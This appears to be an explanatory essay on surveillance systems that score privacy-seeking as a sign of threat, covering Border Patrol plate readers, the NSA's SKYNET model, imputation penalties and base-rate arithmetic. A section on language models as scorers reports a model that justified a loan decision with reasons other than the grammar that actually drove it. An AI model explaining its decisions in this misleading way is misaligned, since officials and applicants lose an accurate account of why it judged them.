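# When AI monitoring treats privacy-seeking as evidence of threat

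## Risk scores, privacy-seeking and adverse inference

Police and border agencies use automated systems to flag possible threats, and some of these systems treat attempts to avoid observation as suspicious. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina toward the Mexican border. The officer cited speeding, but the US Border Patrol had asked for the stop, and officers questioned Gutierrez Lugo about his route using records from license plate cameras. They found no contraband but arrested him over the cash he was carrying, and prosecutors never brought charges (Tau and Burke 2025, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Associated Press).

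The case raises a question that police faced long before they had such software. How much may an official infer about people because they are hard to observe, or because they travel and pay in ways that seem meant to avoid observation? The answer matters to people whom these systems flag by mistake and to people who deliberately avoid observation and have every right to.

### The basic terms

A risk score is a number or rank that a system assigns to a person to estimate how likely they are to be a threat. The system computes it from features, which are individual pieces of information about the person, such as the road they took or whether their car is a rental. A flag is an alert that singles someone out because their score passed a threshold or they met a fixed rule. A false positive is a harmless person whom the system flags, as Gutierrez Lugo appears to have been, from the public record.

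An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court or an official draws against someone because of what they withheld, refused or destroyed. USLegal's *Adverse Inference Law and Legal Definition* gives the example of a party to a lawsuit who destroys documents. The judge tells the jury that it may assume the contents would have hurt that party. According to *Adverse Inferences*, a section of an American text on evidence law, courts may also take an escape, an alias or an attempt to bribe a witness as a sign of "consciousness of guilt", though such conduct is often ambiguous.

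A scoring system that adds points for a detour around a checkpoint relies on the same adverse inference. The large difference is that in a lawsuit, a party who fails to produce evidence knows that someone has asked for it and can explain. A driver is asked for nothing before a camera photographs the car, and has no occasion to explain the detour until an officer stops them.

### One flag, from camera to arrest

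Border Patrol's license plate reader program is a good example to examine in detail because its parent agency, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), has published part of the design and reporters have described much of the rest.

CBP's (2017) privacy impact assessment, a public document in which a federal agency sets out the privacy risks of a technology, describes high-speed cameras that photograph all passing vehicles. Software turns each picture into a "read" that records the plate number, make and model, state, camera, coordinates, date and time. The picture may also show the driver and passengers. Some cameras are at border crossings and checkpoints, some are mounted on patrol vehicles, and agents hide others along known smuggling routes. The mobile and hidden cameras are meant to help agents spot travel patterns that suggest illegal activity near the border.

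Three years later the agency added access to commercial databases, which collect license plate reads from sources such as parking garages, toll cameras and repossession companies. It promised not to use the commercial data to generate new leads or identify new patterns, but that promise does not cover its own cameras. In the same update, CBP (2020) conceded that a person can opt out only by avoiding the area, and that this is "generally unrealistic".

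A single plate read reveals little, but hundreds of reads of one plate make a movement history. The agency uses these histories to build what it calls "patterns of life", records of usual movements against which a departure looks abnormal. A former CBP official told Tau and Burke that this work included judging whether drivers were purposely avoiding official checkpoints. Checkpoints have plate readers, so the one way of opting out that CBP named is very close to conduct that can count against a driver. The public has a fairly full description of how the data is collected but hardly any of how it is used to judge drivers. The reporters could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround, so it is unclear whether it produces a score or applies simple rules. Biometric Update's *Border Patrol’s monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns* pointed out that CBP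 has not published a separate privacy assessment for the pattern-recognition system.

An agent then reviews the flag. Under the 2017 rules, an agent who finds a vehicle's behavior interesting searches earlier license plate reads and checks law enforcement databases for any past link to crime. CBP also wrote that officers will not act solely on an alert and must first have the proper level of suspicion. How much this protects drivers depends on what evidence the agent adds. If the databases turn up nothing and the agent passes on a tip because the route looks odd, the review has added nothing to the flag. This does happen. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of group chats in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies traded tips based on little more than a quick trip to the border and back. The chats cover two months, so they don't show how typical this is.

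Then a local officer looks for a traffic violation. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the real reason from the driver. Gutierrez Lugo was stopped this way. So was Alek Schott, a Houston man who won a federal jury verdict against Bexar County in September 2026, according to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026). Gutierrez Lugo consented to a search. When it turned up nothing, the officer treated the cash as suspicious instead and arrested him for money laundering and organized criminal activity. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers in Latino communities who are used to paying in cash. Prosecutors tried to seize the money, the truck and the trailer, but eventually gave up. The owner of the trucking company estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

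CBP told the reporters that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a strict policy framework and constitutional protections govern their use. It would not describe specific operations, citing national security.

### Privacy protests

Some of the people such a system flags will be avoiding it deliberately, for reasons unrelated to crime. In *Privacy Protests* (2013), the law professor Elizabeth Joh defines privacy protests as actions people take to block or thwart government surveillance for reasons unrelated to criminal wrongdoing. She excludes people who commit crimes to make their point, for instance by destroying cameras, and she sets aside surveillance by companies. She includes people who would never call themselves protesters. A teenager who always avoids the police in Brownsville, a heavily policed part of New York, may be doing much the same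 thing as a libertarian who erases his traces online.

Privacy-seeking is a wider term that covers any lawful conduct that reduces what others can observe about a person, whatever the motive. For example, a burglar who pays cash for a prepaid phone is seeking privacy but not protesting.

Joh sorts the conduct into four types, drawing on a longer list by the sociologist Gary Marx. She finds criminals doing something similar for each type.

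| Move | What the person does | Everyday example | Criminal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds out whether anyone is watching, and how | Checks the car for a GPS tracker | A drug seller makes a new buyer try the product, to expose undercover police |
| Avoidance | Goes or pays where nobody is recording | Pays cash and leaves the store loyalty card at home | A gang keeps changing its meeting places |
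| Blocking | Stays in view but keeps the information out of reach | Draws the blinds or encrypts messages | A shoplifter carries goods past the scanners in a foil-lined bag |
| Masking | Supplies false or misleading information | Misspells their own name in an online account | A fugitive uses false license plates |

Blocking and masking both keep true information from the police, but only masking is meant to deceive. Because the police may never learn that someone has misled them, a scoring system would probably detect avoidance and blocking more readily than masking. The most skillful deceivers would then be among the people it is least likely to flag.

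Joh mainly argues that the police and the law barely distinguish any of this from criminal evasion. She says this is partly because patrol officers look for whatever is out of place, and because many people, officers included, assume that the innocent have "nothing to hide". In 2011, New York officers stopped nearly 700,000 people under stop-and-frisk. They cited "furtive movement" to justify just over half of the stops, and immediately released 88 percent of the people they stopped. These figures are good evidence that police often suspect the wrong person, but weaker evidence about evasion in particular, because the 88 percent covers stops for every reason.

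The rest of her explanation is the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. To detain someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which is more than a hunch, but the Supreme Court lets officers base it on facts that fit innocence just as well as guilt. Refusing to cooperate is not enough by itself, but running away in a high-crime neighborhood can be. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Court upheld the stop of Sam Wardlow, who fled from the police in such a part of Chicago and turned out to have an illegal gun. Joh argues that until the officers found the gun, his running was as consistent with a privacy protest as with a crime, and the law gave them no reason to distinguish between the two.

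She was writing mainly about officers on patrol, but her argument applies more strongly to automated scoring. When detectives already have a suspect, a stranger's avoidance of cameras hardly matters. She argues that it matters when police have no suspect and search a population for suspicious patterns, which is what plate readers and risk scores are used to do. Cameras also do not record motive, which in her account is the only difference between protest and evasion.

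### Three reasons why a person may be hard to observe

Joh mentions a third group only in passing, one that falls between the criminal and the protester. The three are easy to confuse because they can leave the same gap in the data.

Some people are hiding a particular crime. A smuggler takes the back road because the main road has a checkpoint.

Some people seek privacy because they object to being watched, by the state or by somebody else. Their reasons may be political or personal. A woman who fears that an abusive husband will trace her may take some of the same steps as a fugitive.

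Many people lack the data. Some are poor and have no choice but to use prepaid phones and cash. Some are old and never bought a smartphone, or have a disability that makes one hard to use. Others have always paid in cash, like the customers whose money Gutierrez Lugo was carrying. None of these people have tried to hide anything, so it is inaccurate to call this evasion.

An inference that works for the smuggler fails for the objector and for the person who lacks the data, but for different reasons. The official is right that the objector acted deliberately but wrong about the purpose. The person who lacks the data never decided to conceal anything, so there is no basis for an adverse inference, which depends on someone having withheld a thing they could have supplied. An objector could in principle look ordinary again by giving up the privacy, but someone who cannot afford a phone contract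 has no such option and will keep looking unusual in the system for as long as they stay poor.

### A legitimate clue, or a penalty on a right

Defenders of these systems argue that criminals do hide, and that evasion is a legitimate clue as long as it is more common among offenders than among everyone else. A closer look can then clear the innocent. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Wardlow's flight, accepting that officers would sometimes stop innocent people. Joh herself accepts much of this argument. She compares some steps to carrying burglar's tools, because they are so extreme or expensive that protest is an unlikely explanation. Someone who asks a surgeon to graft new skin onto their fingertips, for example, is probably a fugitive. She also thinks that modern governments need some surveillance.

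Critics hold that counting evasion toward a risk score penalizes people for using their rights. People may lawfully draw their blinds, encrypt their messages, decline to answer an officer's questions and drive home the long way. If any of this raises their score, the state penalizes them at the roadside before anybody has shown that they did something wrong. Four days after the Associated Press story, Senator Markey's office (2025) made this kind of objection in a letter to CBP, complaining that algorithmic flags had reportedly led to stops, searches and arrests "without any apparent cause or due process". Joh adds that officials can learn from widespread privacy protests that people no longer trust a government agency, and that they lose this information when they treat the protesters as suspects.

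The two positions are not exact opposites. The first rests largely on a claim about frequency, so data can count against it. If harmless people take the same steps almost as often as offenders do, those steps are weak evidence of wrongdoing. The second position could hold even if the evidence were strong. For example, a refusal to talk to the police might well be informative, but American courts still do not accept it, on its own, as grounds for a stop.

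The response to a flag also matters. A second look at a file barely affects a harmless person, while an arrest and a seized truck seriously harmed Gutierrez Lugo and his employer. CBP acknowledged the difference, at least on paper, when it ruled out acting on an alert alone.

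## How automated systems turn avoidance into a score

Systems with a fuller public record than Border Patrol's show four ways that avoiding observation can raise a risk score. An official can write a rule that counts avoidance against a person, or a model can learn to associate it with risk from the records of known offenders. Software can also measure how far a person deviates from a group's norm, or treat missing information as a sign of risk. One system can combine several of these methods.

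### Written rules

The simplest way to turn avoidance into a score is for an official to write a rule that gives a flag or extra points to anyone who does a certain thing. The police app in China's Xinjiang region applies such a rule to people who stop using a phone. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote rules of this kind for phone records from Pakistan in a program called SKYNET, which The Intercept (2015) reported on from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

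The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of the agency's slides on behavior analytics, lists questions that analysts wanted to answer with the data. The first is who traveled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they called on arrival. The next is which of these travelers also behaved unusually, such as by "frequent handset swapping or powering down". Another slide lists "excessive" swapping of SIM cards and phones that only receive calls.

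People can read a written rule and argue with it. Whoever writes "frequent" has to decide how often that is, and an inspector who gets hold of the rule can ask why. The list of questions counted switching off a phone only against people who already fitted a travel profile, which is much narrower than counting it against everyone. But a rule's accuracy depends on its author's guess about how offenders behave, and people also swap SIM cards for ordinary reasons, such as getting a cheaper tariff.

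### Learning from known offenders

A trained model can penalize avoidance without an explicit rule. Developers supply records of people they believe to be offenders and people they assume are harmless. The training software finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups, and the resulting model scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the offenders. If the offenders in the examples tended to switch off their phones, the model will probably raise the scores of other people who do.

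SKYNET's analysts also trained a model to find couriers who carried messages for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. Another slide deck that The Intercept published, dated June 2012, describes the experiment. It covered about 55 million "selectors" (phone identities) seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. For each one, the analysts computed 80 features from call records, covering its pattern of life, social network and travel. They had only seven examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card.

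The analysts first averaged the seven couriers' data and searched for phones close to that average. When they set this detector to catch half of the couriers, it also flagged 20 percent or more of ordinary phones. They then tried a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a random part of the data. To test it, they trained the model on six of the couriers and on ordinary phones, then checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this for each courier. The ordinary phones came from a random sample of 100,000, and the analysts assumed that all of them were harmless.

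To get more examples, they searched one NSA office's reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. These extra examples sharply reduced false positives.

| Training examples | Couriers missed | Ordinary phones wrongly flagged | In the sample of 100,000 | Among 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known couriers | Half | 0.18% | 180 | About 99,000 |
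| The seven, plus numbers from "courier" reports | Half | 0.008% | 8 | About 4,400 |

The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) gave the higher figure as nearly 99,000 people. The slides count phone identities, and one person may have several, so the number of people would be somewhat lower. The rates are also very uncertain, because the better rate is based on about eight phones out of 100,000 and "half of the couriers" means three or four couriers. The analysts did not estimate how many couriers there were in Pakistan, so we cannot calculate what share of the flags would have been correct.

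The analysts also ran the better model on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, more than 30 times as many as expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result does suggest that the model had found some pattern. But the test measured only agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong for some of the 21, and it provides no evidence about the other 479.

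### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide names his employer and also labels him a member of Al Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied both memberships. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages. His work required him to travel to see militants and call people who knew them, so his phone records might look much like a courier's.

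Some retellings claim more than the slides show. An Ars Technica article, as reposted in Gorilla Radio Blog's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), called Zaidan the program's highest-rated target, but his phone scored highest only among phones that had made those trips. The slide also includes a terrorist watch-list number for him, so the government had apparently suspected him before the model scored him.

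Nothing in the slides suggests that Zaidan was hiding, so his case is better evidence that a model can misclassify a reporter's work as a courier's than that it penalizes privacy. It is also unclear whether the avoidance features were used, because neither deck lists the model's 80 features. Handset swapping and powering down do appear in the slides on behavior analytics, next to an entry for "courier machine learning models".

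### Criticism of the method, and what is unknown

Patrick Ball, who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that a flaw in the training made the results scientifically unsound. His objections included the very small number of known terrorists available to train and test a model. He also said the agency's measure of success would be worthless if it had tested the model on the same records used to train it. The slides show that the analysts partly avoided this second problem by holding back each known courier in turn. But the seven couriers may well have known each other or worked the same routes. If so, a held-back courier would resemble the other six far more than an unknown courier would, and the model would perform better in the test than in use.

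The analysts chose the extra training examples partly for their "interesting" travel, so a model trained on them was bound to treat interesting travel as a sign that someone is a courier. This may explain some of the fall in false positives, but the slides do not contain enough detail to check.

Some of the criticism has a fair reply. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* reported that a writer in The Guardian had disputed both The Intercept's and Ars Technica's accounts. The model was meant to find people who moved and made calls like couriers, who could lead the agency to someone else. By that standard, placing a man who had met bin Laden near the top of the ranking was a success. The error was in the slide's label, which treated contact with Al Qaeda as membership.

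It is unknown whether anyone was harmed because of a SKYNET score. The analysts called their results preliminary, and the slides on behavior analytics include a "human in the loop" who reviews the travel reports. But Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than the content of calls, though he was not speaking about SKYNET in particular. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the program. It also did not respond to SPYSCAPE's question, reported in *SKYNET*, about whether it still used the program or a variation of it.

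Zaidan sued because he believed the score had put him on a list of people the United States may kill. In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump* because he had not plausibly alleged a link between SKYNET and such a list. He had not alleged that a drone had struck anyone the program had identified. The court ruled on his allegations, so its decision does not establish that there was no link.

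### Distance from normal

Anomaly detection software works out what is usual for a group and scores each person by how far they differ from it. It does this without rules about particular conduct or examples of offenders. Border Patrol's comparison of drivers with their patterns of life seems to be a version of this.

Suppose a system records how many hours a week each phone in a town is off. The average is 2 hours, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average, is also 2 hours. A person's score is their hours minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, and the system flags anyone above 3. A woman who switches off her phone for 10 hours a week, because she attends a support group and does not want anyone to know, scores (10 − 2) / 2 = 4, so the system flags her.

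The town's night-shift workers switch off their phones to sleep, for an average of 9 hours with a standard deviation of 3. If the system compares her with them instead, her score falls to (10 − 9) / 3, or about 0.3. Her behavior is the same, so she looked suspicious because of the group she was compared with.

The calculation also uses no information about crime. A score of 4 means that her habit is rare, and someone has to assume that rare habits go with threats. This makes the method especially hard on people who seek privacy, because the fewer people take a precaution, the higher each of them scores. The argument for the method is that investigators sometimes have no known offenders to learn from, or expect new ones to behave differently from the old. A list of unusual cases may then be the best starting point available.

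### Blank fields

Every scoring system must handle missing information. Developers often fill the gap with a default value, a practice called imputation, and the choice of value can decide the outcome.

Suppose a border system adds up points and sends anyone with 40 or more for questioning. Travel history is worth between 0 and 30 points, and most people get about 5. A man has 20 points from everything else and no travel history on file. If the system enters 0 for the blank, he has 20 points. If it enters the average, he has 25. If it enters the maximum, as a cautious designer might choose, he has 50, and an officer questions him. A designer could reasonably argue that without the high default, anyone with a bad record would try to keep it off the file. But the same default applies to people who have no record because they have never traveled.

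A trained model can learn a similar penalty even if its developers choose an innocuous default. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three health insurance customers who live in New South Wales and have the basic plan. Two share a fitness score from an app, and their treatment costs $3,000 and $5,000. The third does not share a score, and their treatment costs $64,000. A model trained on these records will predict about $64,000 for the next such customer who declines to share. If it ignored the missing score and used only the state and the plan, it would predict the average of the three, $24,000.

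They then tested this on eight standard datasets. For each, they trained a random forest on data that included an optional item, with zeros in place of blanks, and compared it with a model trained without the item. In a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, the optional item was the number of prior offenses. Among people whose number was missing, the share with a favorable prediction fell from 51 percent to 33 percent. The penalty persisted with other ways of filling in the blanks, other kinds of models and several standard fairness constraints.

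The size of the drop is weak evidence about real people who withhold data, because Leemann and colleagues created the gaps themselves in six of the eight datasets and made them depend on the hidden value. The other two datasets had gaps of their own, but they describe a water treatment plant and horses with colic. Favorable predictions fell by about 5 percentage points for the horses and by less than the margin of error for the water plant. The experiments do show that when gaps carry information, models trained in the ordinary way learn to use it.

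### Penalties that nobody intended

This happens because developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible without telling it which kinds of evidence are fair to use. In the reoffending data, the error rate for people with blanks was 41.5 percent when the model could see the blanks and 44.5 percent when it had no access to the optional item. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement and have no reason to investigate it. The training records can also introduce the penalty. If police mostly searched people who avoided them, most known offenders will be people who avoided the police, and a system trained on those records can start a feedback loop.

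Deleting the offending feature may not solve the problem, because other features often carry the same information. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people regularly switch off their phones, and that the developers remove this feature from the model but keep the number of calls per week. A phone that is often off receives fewer calls, so 80 of the 100 have a low number, as do 90 of the other 900. Of the 170 people with few calls, 47 percent regularly switch off their phones, compared with 10 percent of the whole population. A low number of calls has become a proxy, a feature that stands in for the missing one. A model that learns to penalize it will still penalize most of the people who switch off their phones, and the deletion will have made things worse for the 90 others who simply get few calls.

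Leemann and colleagues account for proxies in their definition of a model that respects a refusal to share. When someone withholds an item, the model may use only the data that person did provide. Its predictions for people who withhold also may not be more accurate than those of the best general model built on the same basic data. If they are, the model must be using additional information about the group, even if nobody can identify the feature that carries it.

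Their remedy is to add a second copy of the record to the training data for every person who shared the item, with the item blanked out. In the insurance example, the blank then appears next to costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, so the model predicts their average, $24,000. In their tests this almost removed the penalty for withholding. It also made predictions less accurate, including in the case that worries designers, where people withhold an item only when sharing it would hurt them. On the reoffending data, a model that was free to exploit the blanks was wrong for 37 percent of people, their method for 41 percent, and a model without the item for 43 percent. An agency could therefore treat refusals neutrally and still learn from the people who share, but its predictions would be less accurate than if it held refusals against people.

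The method also needs an identifiable omission, such as a skipped question on an application form. A driver who takes a back road produces a different set of plate reads rather than a blank, and there is no list of basic data that the driver agreed to share.

### Language models as scorers

An official can also give a case file to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and ask how suspicious the person seems. This can combine several of the same routes, since the instructions may contain a written rule, the file may have blanks, and the model brings associations from its training text that nobody at the agency chose or can easily inspect.

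No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether language models rate people as more suspicious for using encryption, staying anonymous or going without a phone. The closest evidence comes from hiring. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, told five models to choose one of three candidates for the same job. The candidates had the same name, gender, race and qualifications, and differed only in whether they answered a question about disability with yes, no or "I do not want to answer". Kamruzzaman and Kim ran about 102,000 comparisons across 16 occupations, with three wordings of the instructions and the candidates in random order.

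All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, so candidates who declined to answer were at a disadvantage with every model. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose these candidates more often than those who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini chose them less often. GPT-4o mini's pattern resembles the inference of an investigator who assumes that silence hides something bad, although the models' brief explanations were mostly about disability, for example that a candidate without one must be more confident.

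The experiment has limits as evidence about suspicion. A model that must choose between identical candidates can turn a very slight preference into a consistent one, so the results show the direction of the bias better than its importance. The five models were small and well behind what an agency could buy in late 2026. Choosing a cashier is also a different task from looking for a smuggler.

Studies of other kinds of judgment give reason for caution about using language models this way. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on real videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras. All three sometimes recommended calling the police while also answering that no crime was taking place. Steigman (2026), in *Do you feel 'judged' by AI?*, describes a newer study in which language models, like people, favored competence and integrity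 but judged trustworthiness more rigidly than people do. The judgments also varied significantly between models, so one agency's software might flag a file that another agency's software would treat as harmless.

Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal the problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that assessed two versions of a loan application with the same financial details. It rejected the version full of grammatical errors, citing the low credit score, and approved the one in flawless English, citing the applicant's low debt and stable profession. Neither explanation mentioned the writing. If a model marked someone down for having no phone records, an officer who checked its explanation might likewise find only a plausible reason based on something else in the file.

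## How much hiding proves

Whether an official writes a rule or a model learns one, the case for counting avoidance toward a risk score is the same short argument:

1. Threats hide more than other people do.
2. A feature that is more common among threats than among other people is evidence that someone is a threat.
3. Officials should use the evidence they have.

If all three premises are true, hiding should raise a person's score. But the premises don't establish by how much, and the increase is often very small.

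### Do threats hide more?

Offenders probably hide more often than harmless people in many cases. A smuggler has a reason to avoid a checkpoint that a commuter lacks, and some criminal groups have paid for their own encrypted phone networks. But judging how much hiding proves requires comparing how often each group hides, and an agency may know neither rate well. Its records of offenders cover only the people it caught. They understate how much offenders hide if careless offenders are easier to catch, and overstate it if officers mostly search people who hide. The agency also needs to know how many harmless people take the same precaution, and people who avoid the police are hard to count.

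The rate of hiding among harmless people also varies by group. Joh suggests that Arab Americans in Detroit or African Americans in the South Bronx may avoid surveillance because they feel the police have intruded needlessly on others in their communities. Suppose 90 percent of people who pose a threat use a private messenger, wherever they live. Among harmless people, 5 percent use it in most of a city, but 20 percent do in one heavily policed neighborhood. The messenger is then 18 times as common among threatening people as among harmless people in most of the city, but only 4.5 times as common in that neighborhood, so using it is much weaker evidence of a threat where people have the most reason to distrust the police.

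In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the mathematician Marco Pollanen proves a similar result for scores that count entries in police and court records. The proof assumes that two groups offend at the same rate, but that harmless people in the more heavily policed group collect more entries. The score is then less accurate for that group at every threshold. Pollanen notes that the gap may narrow if heavier policing also adds entries to offenders' records.

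### From a ratio to a probability

The figure of 18 is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a feature is among threats than among everyone else. Any feature with a ratio above 1 is evidence of threat, so the second premise is mathematically correct. But the probability that a flagged person is a threat also depends on the base rate, the share of threats in the population being scored.

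Suppose a million people include 100 threats, a base rate of 0.01 percent. As before, 90 percent of the threats and 5 percent of the others use a private messenger, and the system flags everyone who uses it. It flags 90 threats and 49,995 of the 999,900 others, so about one in 556 flagged people is a threat. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to be a threat as the average person, yet more than 99.8 percent of the flags are wrong.

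A quicker way to get this result is to multiply the odds before the flag that someone is a threat by the likelihood ratio, which gives the odds after the flag. Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 9,999, or about 1 to 556. A flag would need a ratio of 9,999 to be right half the time in this population.

Overlooking the base rate is known as the base rate fallacy. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, a guide to the screening of airline passenger records by the digital rights group epicenter.works, illustrates it with the same population of a million people, 100 of them terrorists. A system that is wrong about only 1 percent of people flags 99 of the terrorists and 9,999 others. A flagged person therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being a terrorist, though many people would guess 99 percent.

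The table shows how much the result depends on how many harmless people share the feature.

| Feature | Threats who have it | Others who have it | Likelihood ratio | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messenger | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| The same messenger, once it is popular | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 499,950 | 0.018% |
| Rare, specialized tool | 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 100 | 47% |
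| Rare tool that most threats do not use | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

The third row best supports the defenders of these systems. When hardly any harmless person has a reason to use a tool, using it can be strong evidence that an investigator shouldn't ignore. Joh's example of surgically altered fingertips fits this case. But few tools are likely to be used by nearly all threats and almost no one else. If only 10 percent of threats use the tool, as in the last row, most flags are wrong again and the system misses 90 of the 100 threats. Such tiny rates are also hard to measure. If 0.05 percent of harmless people use the tool instead of 0.01 percent, the share of correct flags in the third row falls from 47 percent to 15 percent.

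Real scoring tools may have much lower ratios than these. Pollanen examined the tools American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent crime before trial. If 3 percent of defendants are arrested for one, a "high risk" label needs a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts the current tools at about 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores to match observed arrest rates cannot close the gap, because it leaves people in the same order. SKYNET's first model had a much higher ratio, about 278, but that is still far below the 9,999 needed in the worked example.

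Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, puts the rate of new global jihadist terrorists in Western countries at about 3 per 100 million people per year. At that rate, a sign must be about 33 million times as common among terrorists as among other people for half the people who show it to be terrorists.

### Should officials use weak evidence?

Defenders can reasonably reply to this arithmetic that a flag is only the first step in an investigation, and that narrowing a million people to 50,000 while keeping 90 of the 100 threats is an achievement. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's 2006 blog post *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* made this point about the NSA. The commenter thought 3 million false positives would be a problem but a system with 30,000 "could actually be useful".

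The worked example supports the commenter up to a point. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check each person and always reaches the right answer. Checking people at random takes 10,000 hours for each threat found, while checking only the flagged people takes about 556. Spending 556 hours may be worthwhile to find a bomber, but not to find a cigarette smuggler.

The comparison changes if analysts could be doing something more useful than checking people at random, such as following up tips about named individuals. Sageman argues that chasing false positives diverts scarce resources from real threats. He says most of them are open sympathizers who never turn to violence unless state agents entrap them, and that pursuing them leads to unfair harassment and even prosecution. The example also assumed that each check was an hour of desk work. If the check is a roadside stop, officers detain 555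 harmless people for every threat they find.

Public opinion gives officials some support. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reported that people's acceptance of false positives was "surprisingly high" in both travel settings it covered. It also warned that these errors expose people to violations of their rights, including the right to an effective remedy in court. Most respondents to such a survey will never be flagged, so their tolerance is weak evidence that the system treats those who are flagged fairly.

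The third premise therefore holds only when the response to a flag is mild enough for the strength of the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 18 may justify opening a file on someone, but it does not justify treating that person as a suspect.

### Counting one trait twice

An official might hope to get strong evidence by combining several weak signs. Suppose 90 percent of threats and 5 percent of other people pay for everything in cash, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 18. Multiplying the two ratios gives 324. If that were the correct combined ratio, about 3 percent of the people who show both signs would be threats instead of 0.18 percent.

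The multiplication is valid only if the two signs are unrelated within each group, so that a harmless person who uses the messenger is no more likely than another harmless person to pay in cash. Then only 0.25 percent of harmless people would do both. But caring about privacy may well lead people to do both. In the extreme case, the 5 percent of harmless people who use the messenger are the same 5 percent who pay in cash, and the 90 percent of threats who use it are also the same 90 percent who pay in cash. The ratio for both signs together is then 18, the same as for one sign alone.

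A second sign adds evidence only to the extent that it distinguishes threats from harmless people among those who already show the first. If 80 percent of the threats who use the messenger pay in cash, and so do 80 percent of the harmless people who use it, learning that someone pays in cash adds nothing.

A points system can make this mistake too if its designer sets the points for each feature separately, because adding them up has much the same effect as multiplying the ratios. A model trained on all the features together can learn that they overlap, but it needs enough examples of real threats, and SKYNET had only seven.

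Long lists of signs can also make chance matches look like strong evidence. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each of which one innocent person in 200 matches by chance. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes, chosen in advance, is about one in 30 decillion (a 3 followed by 34 zeros). That figure would mislead an investigator, because the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000. The average innocent person matches 5, and about one in 4,400 matches at least 15, so in a city of a million innocent people the system flags about 226.

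That calculation treats the attributes as unrelated. Pollanen shows that related attributes behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so a match on 15 of them is weaker evidence than 15 independent matches would be. Someone who decides to leave less of a trail may pay in cash, block trackers, refuse loyalty cards and encrypt messages, and a long checklist would count that one decision many times.

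### When offenders adapt

Likelihood ratios also change when people learn what a system counts against them. Careful offenders have the strongest reason to drop a habit that raises their score. Suppose people learn that the system flags the messenger, and 70 of the 90 threats who used it switch to something less conspicuous. The ratio falls from 18 to 4, and the share of flags that are correct falls to 0.04 percent. If only the most careless 2 percent of threats kept using it, messenger users would be less likely than average to be threats, and the system would send officers to the safer group.

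Designers of such systems have long known that terrorists may adapt to avoid detection. In *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2007) quotes Admiral John Poindexter, who led Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal data for suspicious patterns. Poindexter wrote in 2003 that the patterns had to draw on past attacks and also on "estimates about how terrorists will adapt to our measures to avoid detection". Unlike the data on past attacks, these estimates are guesses about people who are trying to avoid detection.

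Scoring can still be useful after people adapt to it. Some offenders are careless or never hear about the system. Others may switch from a secure messenger to something easier to intercept, which helps the police even if the flag catches nobody. Harmless people may also stop using the messenger because they fear being flagged. If half of them stopped while 20 percent of threats kept using it, the ratio would recover to 8, but only because tens of thousands of people had given up a lawful precaution.

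An agency can slow people's adaptation to its monitoring by not disclosing which features its system uses. That is a legitimate reason for refusing to explain a score, but the refusal also prevents people from showing that their scores are wrong.

### Encryption for everyone

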